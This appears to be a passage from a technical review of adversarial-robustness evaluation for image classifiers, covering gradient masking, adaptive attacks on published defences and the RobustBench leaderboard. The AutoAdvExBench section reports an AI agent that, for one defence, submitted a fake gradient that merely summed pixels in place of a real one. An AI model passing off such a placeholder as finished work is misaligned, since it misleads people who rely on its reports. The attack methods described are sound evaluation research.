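With k = 2, the outputs (5.0, 3.1, 3.0, 1.0) become (5.0, 3.1, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.2, the result jumps to (5.0, 0, 3.2, 0). A deep network has many such layers, so its loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on.

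Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the defence's designers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss near unaltered images and saw it jump even for perturbations smaller than 0.1% of the pixel range.

Their final attack ignores the plateaus and estimates the slope of the loss over a wider region. It compares the loss at many random points on opposite sides of the current image. In a standard form, the estimate is

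$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

where each δ_j is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They used M = 20,000 points per step and set σ to 8/255, the same as the budget. Measuring differences in the loss matters here, because an average of backpropagated gradients would leave out the jumps. (The formula printed in their appendix does average gradients, but the text describes finite differences.)

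One hundred steps of the attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from a published 50.0% to 0.16%. The accuracy of a version without adversarial training fell from 13.1% to zero. The attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, while AutoAttack uses fewer than 10,000 passes.

This result does not show how much tailoring would add to AutoAttack on the leaderboard's k-Winners-Take-All network, which has a different architecture. RobustBench notes that the drop from 18.50% to 7.40% on that network came from AutoAttack's own component attacks. An attack like that of Tramèr and colleagues might well lower the figure further.

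### Geometry-aware reweighting

Later defences masked their gradients less obviously. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from the idea that adversarial training wastes a network's capacity on images that are already hard to attack. The trainer counts the steps κ, out of at most K, for which an image stays correctly classified during PGD, and weights its loss by

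$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before rescaling the weights within each batch. With λ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that survives all K steps.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained such a network on CIFAR-10 alone and changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by ten before computing cross-entropy. "Friendly" adversarial training, the second method in the table, trains on perturbed images that only just cause an error. The perturbation budget is 0.031, and the figures for the ordinary attacks come from the original papers.

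| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps, 5 restarts | 20 steps, logits × 10 | 40 steps, 5 restarts, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 46.08% | 52.61% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 45.80% | 68.63% | 69.30% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 50.32% | 43.89% | 43.27% |

Reweighting leads adversarial training by 7.03 points under the ordinary 20-step attack, but it comes last when networks are ranked by their lowest figures, 2.81 points behind adversarial training. The comparison is imperfect because Hitaj and colleagues' retrained network may differ a little from the original.

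The effect probably arises because cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. If one wrong logit is 1 higher than another, its class gets 2.7 times the weight. Multiplying the logits by ten widens the gap to 10 and raises the ratio of the weights to about 22,000, so the attack behaves much like one that uses the margin loss. This helps when a network's logits lie close together. The multiplication weakened the attack on the other two networks, which Hitaj and colleagues attribute to gradients that shrink towards zero.

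AutoAttack would probably have exposed the problem without any tailoring, since its ratio loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Hitaj and colleagues did not run it on their network, but the leaderboard includes a version trained with extra data. That version kept 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, classifying only 11 more images correctly than the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which has the same architecture. A large part of its apparent lead under cross-entropy therefore came from the choice of attack.

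### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

AutoAttack did much worse on "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds them all to one network. It then reads a prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores, and takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

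The defence looked convincing because it scored well under AutoAttack and because large perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" produced images with cat-like features. Robust networks often have this second property, so it seemed to show that the gradients were sound.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and attacked it on 100 test images at 8/255. Because the defence is randomised, they averaged each figure over ten runs.

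| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
| With more averaging and the margin loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this and a tailored Auto-PGD | 10.9% |

The largest drop in accuracy, 21.4 points, came from attacking a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferring the images to the real defence. Transfer attacks are often weak, but this copy had the same weights as the real defence. The final version of the attack averaged up to 100 gradients at each step. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the tailored attacks lowered accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%.

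Croce and Hein had concluded that AutoAttack also suits randomised defences, but this case is a clear exception. The final figure comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about three points, much smaller than the 51-point drop.

### Warning signs

An evaluator would like to know that a PGD result is unreliable before spending weeks on a better attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, each of which a sound attack should not produce:

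1. A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
5. A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

These checks take little work and would have exposed problems in several of the defences above. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images transferred from another network. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence based on error-correcting codes from 57% to 5% at a budget of 0.031. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*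 recommends plotting accuracy against the budget for this reason. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All had published no such plot.

The signs show that an attack is weak, but the defence may still be robust. For example, Square Attack beats gradient attacks on most robust MNIST networks, including some that keep about 90% accuracy under every attack tried. The signs can also be missing when an attack is weak. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small PGD steps hardly lowered the accuracy of the reweighted network. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear sign in the published tests of The Odds are Odd, which reported few figures beyond its detection rates.

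Roland Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test of an attack. The evaluator keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer, and trains the new layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered model. Since an adversarial example is known to exist, any failure to find one is due to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to "Ensemble everything everywhere", the attack used in that paper found only 60% of the planted examples. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples for the real defence, which could be harder to find.

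*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program that automatically measures how close a PGD run came to a point where the gradient offers no further improvement. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations the program flagged for gradient masking did have it. This figure leaves out the masked models that the program missed, which are the ones that would mislead a ranking.

### Whether a tailored result can be compared with others

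Adaptive attacks have no fixed settings, so their results depend on the skill and patience of the evaluator. A defence that three experts attack for a month may end up with a lower robust accuracy than an equally weak one that nobody has studied. This is a serious problem for ranking models, so leaderboards use a standard attack.

Evaluators also make mistakes. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues contained perturbations up to ten times the permitted size, because their program ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence and data, much as the MadryLab organisers did with every entry.

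With such a script, readers don't have to trust the evaluator when an attack succeeds, but they still do when it fails. Adaptive tests are therefore much better for refuting robustness claims than for confirming them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so a standardised test would again make some defences look more robust than they are. They compared their tailored attacks with AutoAttack on four defences, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that the tailored attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on defences that detect and reject adversarial images. A reasonable compromise is to rank by the standard attack and correct an entry when a tailored one does better, as RobustBench did after BPDA lowered the measured robustness of the MeanSparse network. Corrections are applied unevenly,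 but each one brings the listed robust accuracy, which is an upper bound, closer to the true value.

### AI agents as evaluators

If AI agents could write adaptive attacks, every defence could get the same expert attention with little effort. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would be able to do this. Two of them, Tramèr and Carlini, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must produce perturbed images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy.

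The researchers found 211 suitable defence papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions, problems that human evaluators also face.

The agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it turned 31 of the 51 published defences into functions that take an image and return class scores, obtained gradients for 22, ran a successful FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a usable gradient. In one case, its solution to the second stage was a false gradient that just added up the pixels. When a defence had gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the cause. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library.

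The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores.

| Agent | Published defences broken | Teaching exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The exercises contain much the same ideas as the published defences but in clean code, so the gap between the columns suggests that untidy research code was a bigger obstacle than the theory of attacks. A perfect score on the published defences may be impossible, because some use adversarial training and may truly keep more than half their clean accuracy under attack. All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

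## The RobustBench leaderboard and how its order depends on the attack

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest attack known. Comparing the two columns shows which ranks depend on the choice of attack.

### Which models the leaderboard admits

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the pixels.
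2. It always gives the same output for the same image.
3. It does not run an optimization procedure while classifying, as a defence does if it searches for the closest image that a generative model can produce.

Defences that break these rules often stop the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If the gradient is zero, a tester must use a weaker gradient-free search or write a BPDA attack for that one defence, which is hard to standardise. If the output is random, averaging the gradients may not be enough, and the definition of robust accuracy changes, because the model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An optimization loop makes backpropagation very difficult or extremely computationally intensive. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard against some kinds of defence, and promise to drop a rule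 once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

A submission also needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the submitters may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model without its weights, using the submitters' own AutoAttack result, but they mark that result as unverified.

RobustBench ranks models by the "best known" column, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. Another column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should not find many errors that the gradient attacks missed. The CIFAR-10 table flags two of its 98 robust models and lists the status of another 31 as unknown.

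### The CIFAR-10 table in 2026

On 2 April 2026, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first. Its best known robust accuracy is 73.71%, which is 29.67 points higher than that of the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a component to the same network and ranked second. The table below shows the top seven entries and two lower ones. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, 94 is the number of layers and 16 is how many times wider they are than in the basic design.

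| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Rank by AutoAttack | Best known | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2 | 73.71% | 1 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 1 | 73.10% | 2 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 4 | 71.59% | 3 |
| Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 6 | 71.07% | 4 |
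| WideResNet-70-16 trained on diffusion-model images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 7 | 70.69% | 5 |
| MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined | 95.19% | 70.08% | 8 | 69.71% | 6 |
| Peng and colleagues, with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 3 | 68.94% | 7 |
| Neural-ODE network | 93.73% | 71.28% | 5 | 64.20% | 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 79 | 44.04% | 79 |

The top ten were the same on 22 May, according to Croce and colleagues' software page. In July, Bunzel found no model in this table newer than 2024.

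Only 17 of the 4,753 pairs formed by the 98 models are in opposite orders in the two columns, and 16 of those involve one of the MeanSparse networks or the neural-ODE network. These reversals matter because they happen near the top, where three of the five highest AutoAttack figures belong to networks whose accuracy fell by more than two points under another attack. The published figures that Croce and Hein re-tested in 2020 showed the same pattern.

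### How MeanSparse works

MeanSparse changes the values inside a finished network. Each layer of an image classifier computes many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different features. Before each activation function, MeanSparse replaces any value a that is close to its channel's average μ with the average itself:

$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

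Here σ is the channel's standard deviation, and α sets the width of the blocked band. If μ is 0.5 and ασ is 0.1, an input of 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker who raises the input to 0.58 does not change the output, but an input of 0.61 is outside the band and passes through unaltered.

Amini and colleagues reason that values near the average are the most common and so carry the least information. Removing the variation among them should therefore lower clean accuracy only slightly while blocking many of an attacker's small changes. On the leading network, clean accuracy fell by 0.08 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.57 points.

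The gradient is zero inside the band. This would interfere with training, so Amini and colleagues add the component afterwards. They freeze the weights, pass the training set through the network once to find μ and σ for every channel, and search for the α that gives the best robustness without hurting clean accuracy. The zero gradient also interferes with PGD, because it gives no direction for moving a value out of the band, even when a slightly larger change would move it out. Values outside the band still pass their gradients on, so the network as a whole can meet the rule about non-zero gradients.

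RobustBench attributes the lower figures for both MeanSparse networks to Auto-PGD, run with each of its two losses and combined with BPDA. The obvious substitute for MeanSparse in the backward pass is the identity function, which would let the gradient through the band as if MeanSparse were not there.

### The neural-ODE network

The network in sixteenth place adds a different component, a neural-ODE block, to an existing robust model. The block treats the network's features as the starting point of a differential equation and solves it numerically to follow them over time. The equation is designed to have stable equilibrium points, so features that start near one stay near it. In principle, a small perturbation then has little effect on the result.

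A transfer attack avoided the block's gradients by running Auto-PGD on the original network, without the block, and then using the resulting images against the model with the block. Together with AutoAttack, it reduced the model's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. The block had probably weakened the gradients, since dynamics that shrink small differences also shrink the derivatives that PGD uses.

Each of the three added components raised accuracy under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack reduced each network's accuracy below that of the model it was built on.

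| Added component | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

These figures remove the evidence that the components helped, but because they are all upper bounds, they don't prove that the components made the networks less robust.

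The reliability flag marks the neural-ODE network and the k-Winners-Take-All network, but neither of the MeanSparse networks. Square Attack evidently found few errors in the MeanSparse networks that the gradient attacks had missed, although BPDA found hundreds. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence that an AutoAttack figure is close to the true robust accuracy.

A large correction does not always change a model's rank. The k-Winners-Take-All network lost 11.10 points, more than any other model, but stayed in 94th place because the models directly above and below it have 29.35% and 1.35%. MixedNUTS lost 0.37 points in a test by its designers, yet it ranks two places higher than it would by AutoAttack alone because two networks that would have been above it lost more.

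### Entries whose two figures agree

For 82 of the 98 models, the AutoAttack and best known accuracies are identical. For another ten they differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, and for one by 0.13. All eleven differences come from tests in which the designers ran MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack. These differences changed the order of only one pair of models. One model was a single image ahead of its neighbour with 62.80% under AutoAttack, but it dropped to 62.76% and is now three images behind.

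Identical figures can mean that stronger attacks failed or that nobody has tried one. The eleven networks with small differences are better evidence, because another strong attack found at most 13 more errors on them. But MultiTargeted and AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD may miss the same errors, since both aim at one wrong class at a time.

Most of the unchanged entries are ordinary networks with adversarial training. AutoAttack has remained reliable on such networks since 2020, so readers can reasonably trust its figures for them more than its figures for networks with an added component designed to block perturbations.

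### How large a gap must be

The table gives accuracies to two decimal places. The median gap between neighbouring models is 0.26 points, or 26 test images, and 21 models lie between 56.0% and 58.1%. Several sources of error are as large as these gaps.

One is the choice of test images. At 73.71% accuracy, 10,000 images give a standard error of 0.44 points. For two models with independent errors, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.62 points, the same as the gap between first and second place. In fact both models face the same test images, and many images are easy or hard for both. If n_A images are correct only for model A and n_B only for model B, then for a small gap

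$$\text{standard error of the gap} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n_A+n_B}}{N}$$

If the top two networks disagree on 400 images, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.20 points, about a third of the 0.61-point gap. If they disagree on 2,000, the standard error is 0.45 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. The two networks share the same trained weights, so they probably disagree on relatively few images. The median gap between neighbours on the leaderboard is 26 images, which reaches two standard errors only if the neighbours disagree on fewer than about 170 images.

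Smaller samples make this much worse. In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues test one network on 50 images. It keeps 58% accuracy under PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's attacks, a difference of three images. On the full test set, it keeps 59.53% under all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

AutoAttack's randomness is negligible by comparison. Over four random seeds, its result for a network with about 62.8% accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points.

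The perturbation budget also varies slightly. Seven of the 98 entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about a tenth of a grey level less. A typical network loses almost four points of accuracy for each grey level added to the budget between 0 and 8, so the smaller budget should raise its score by 0.3 to 0.4 points, enough to affect ranks. The network trained with geometry-aware reweighting uses the smaller budget and is 0.11 points ahead of the one from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which uses 8/255. At equal budgets, the geometry-aware network would probably be behind.

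### Ranking networks and ranking training methods

Each entry in the table is one trained network, and its accuracy depends on routine training settings as well as the training method, though researchers often read the table as a ranking of methods. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind 21 published defences and found three different values for weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. They trained the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture with each value, using ordinary PGD adversarial training at 8/255.

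| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps, 5 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack varied by 5.76 points, but clean accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the difference. Training with Adam instead of the usual optimiser lowered robust accuracy by a similar amount, from 52.19% to 46.52%.

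Training settings account for much of the apparent difference between methods. On the leaderboard, the TRADES network is 9.04 points ahead of the network of Mądry and colleagues, though both use a WideResNet-34-10. When Pang and colleagues trained that architecture by both methods with a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES scored 53.83% and ordinary adversarial training scored 52.19%, a gap of 1.64 points. They also kept the version of each network that did best under PGD during training, which prevents a loss of robustness from training too long. With a larger network, changing the weight decay moved TRADES to 54.39%, ahead of every model then listed that was trained without extra data.

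One of their experiments shows that PGD can understate how much a change in training reduces robustness. They ended the training attack early on some images, as "friendly" adversarial training does. In one version, this lowered the WideResNet-34-10's accuracy by 0.19 percentage points under PGD and by 2.38 points under AutoAttack.

Changing only the random seed matters much less. Over five runs of TRADES with different seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031. A one-point gap between two plain networks therefore probably reflects a real difference between those networks. It is weak evidence that one method is better than the other unless the researchers also matched the settings, because without matched settings even a five-point gap could come from weight decay alone.

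### Extra images and larger networks

The leaders' main advantages are more training images and larger networks. Each of the top 37 entries used images beyond the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, either real or produced by a generative model. The best network trained without extra images reaches 58.09%, 15.62 points below the leader.

Some RobustBench entries allow fairly controlled comparisons of training data or network size. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) have robust accuracies of 57.14% without extra training data and 65.87% with it. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic images with networks of three sizes, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for a small 18-layer network to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

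The first-placed network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the basic method close to earlier ones, with the TRADES loss and ten PGD steps of 2/255 per image, and worked mainly on how to divide computation between a larger network and more images. Their WideResNet-82-8 is about a third the size of the network in fifth place and took the same amount of computation to train, but its robust accuracy is 0.90 points higher.

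### Scaling fits and the predicted ceiling

To find the best division, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They made the images with several generators and measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. Lower values are better, and theirs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

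$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{b}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{e}$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third remains however large both become, and it is smallest when the synthetic images are as good as real ones.

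According to the fits, network size and the number of images should increase at roughly the same rate if the synthetic images are good, but more of the computation should go into a larger network if they are poor. Earlier leaders were far from the best split of computation between network size and images, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation.

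The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the current leader used. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from one family of networks and one training method. The fit is good evidence that scaling up this method alone will bring slow progress, but much weaker evidence for a ceiling at 90%. The fits also use accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the margin loss, which is about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

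### Attacked images that also mislead people

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". The usual budget of 8/255 is meant to rule out such changes, but it sometimes fails to do so on 32-by-32 images.

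A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would therefore score only about 90% on the leaderboard. Models at 74% still make many errors that people would not, so images whose labels are no longer right do not explain most of the remaining gap. But these images could distort comparisons more as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on larger photographs in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If the same is true of CIFAR-10, the best models are tested on more of these mislabeled images.

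### Two papers from 2026 that use the leaderboard

Ranking by robust accuracy does not show how much accuracy a model loses on unaltered images. Bunzel measured this loss in several ways for 186 models in four RobustBench tables. Compared with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, the robust models at 8/255 lose 12.01 points on average, and the ten most robust lose 5.85. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss is 8.52 points on ImageNet, about a point more than on CIFAR-10, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these architecture matches are approximate because nobody had published a clean accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design.

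Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column alone and so names the larger MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. This ranking also puts the neural-ODE network in the top ten. The choice hardly affects the main finding, since ranking by best known accuracy would change the top ten's average clean accuracy only from 93.65% to 93.52%. But it does lead Bunzel to name the wrong model as the most robust.

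*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a robust accuracy that would rank first on the leaderboard. Its method replaces the last layer of an existing robust network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. On Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The test used the paper's shortened AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100, on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points at that sample size, though using the same images for both networks makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

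A larger concern is the design itself, because the typical examples depend partly on the network's predictions for the other images in the same batch, which can change abruptly. The paper acknowledges that this obstructs gradient attacks, so it also reports results on images transferred from attacks on the original network and a smoother copy. That is a better test than AutoAttack alone. But MeanSparse and the neural-ODE block also seemed to add one to five points to an existing network, and those gains disappeared when someone found a better way around the added component, so a 2.3-point gain from a shortened test is not yet good evidence of a new leader.

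### Defence leaderboards for MNIST

MNIST appears to have no maintained defence leaderboard. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the four robustness tables that Bunzel found in 2026 cover the same data sets. The nearest equivalent for MNIST is the list of nine models that Croce and Hein published with AutoAttack. RobustBench grew out of the AutoAttack leaderboard, and Croce and colleagues say they now actively maintain only RobustBench. The MNIST challenge of Mądry and colleagues, which closed in 2022, ranked attacks on a single network.

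An MNIST table under RobustBench's current rules would also need more manual checking. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of those nine networks, usually by much more than 0.2 points, so it would probably trigger the reliability flag for most of them.

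## Rankings at other perturbation sizes and under other norms

Most of the comparisons so far use one perturbation budget per data set and one norm (the rule for measuring a perturbation's size). A model that leads at 8/255 may trail at 4/255 or under a different norm. A better attack may not remove this reversal, because both rankings can be correct.

### Robustness curves

For each test image, let d_i be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, with d_i = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

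$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\;\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}$$

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposes showing how robustness varies with the budget ε instead of reporting it at a single point. These curves can never rise as ε grows, but two of them can still cross many times. For example, model A might keep 90%, 50% and 40% accuracy at three increasing budgets, and model B 80%, 60% and 30%. A then leads at the smallest and largest budgets, and B leads at the middle one.

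Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved a general version of this in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. They also found crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks that they attacked with PGD. The table converts their error rates to accuracy. Margin regularization is a training penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

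| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training falls from first place to third and then to fourth. These networks have only two convolutional layers and are far less robust than those on the leaderboards, so the table shows that rankings can change with the perturbation budget, but not how often this happens among strong models. Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one budget, so readers could not check them for such changes.

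*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy against both the perturbation budget and the number of attack iterations, for 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. In white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the TRADES network was more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The larger budget is almost five times the 8/255 used for the usual ranking, where TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under the basic iterative method.

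Another pair of networks swaps rank at smaller budgets. One adds random noise inside its layers and averages several predictions, and the other was trained with a certified method for a budget of 2/255. The basic iterative method succeeded on half the images at a budget of 0.018 against the noisy network and 0.016 against the certified one, so the noisy network leads at about 0.017, or just over 4/255. At 8/255, the certified network leads 34.3% to 23.5%.

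The number of iterations can also reverse a ranking. ADP, which trains three networks to make different mistakes and combines their predictions, kept 56.0% accuracy at 8/255 under the one-step FGSM, level with the network of Mądry and colleagues and above the certified network's 36.6%. Under the basic iterative method, with 20 steps of 0.15ε according to the paper's appendix, ADP kept 12.2% and the certified network 34.3%.

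A change in ranking means something different when it comes from changing the number of attack iterations than when it comes from changing the perturbation budget. At a fixed budget, each model has one true robust accuracy, and the ADP result shows that a one-step attack was too weak a search. When the budget changes, the true robust accuracy changes too, so a tester has to decide which budgets matter.

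### The MNIST network beyond its training budget

Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network at budgets other than the 0.3 used in training. Accuracy was as high or higher at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy more gradually beyond its training budget.

The probable cause is the thresholding in the MNIST network's first layer. Of the layer's 32 filters, the network uses only three, and each of these has a single non-zero weight. Each filter therefore computes

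$$\max(0,\; a\,x - b)$$

for one pixel value x at a time, where a and b are constants. The output is zero for any pixel below b/a. If that threshold were 0.35, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could not produce any output from a blank pixel. At a budget of 0.4, the attacker could push every blank pixel in the image past the threshold, so the protection would fail everywhere at once.

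Thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

Risse and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern in networks trained with margin regularization for a budget of 0.1. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the robustness curve bent at about that budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough for the networks to pass the test at 0.1.

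Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, the MNIST network also looked far more robust than it was. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, and a length of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 pixels from blank to full ink. The network had trained against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, yet PGD failed to find adversarial examples for many images even at a length of 4.5. An early version of the paper treated this as real robustness.

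A later version adds a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the result misclassified. This attack and Square Attack both showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested. The thresholds had probably masked the gradients that PGD needs.

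### Minimum-norm attacks

A PGD run tests one budget. Dong and colleagues drew full curves with such attacks by running them repeatedly on each image, narrowing the range of budgets until they found the smallest at which the attack succeeded. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, searches directly for the smallest successful change, and the size of the change it finds is an estimate of d_i. The fraction of images whose estimate exceeds ε gives the accuracy at budget ε. The estimate can be larger than d_i but never smaller, so the curve is an upper bound on the true one.

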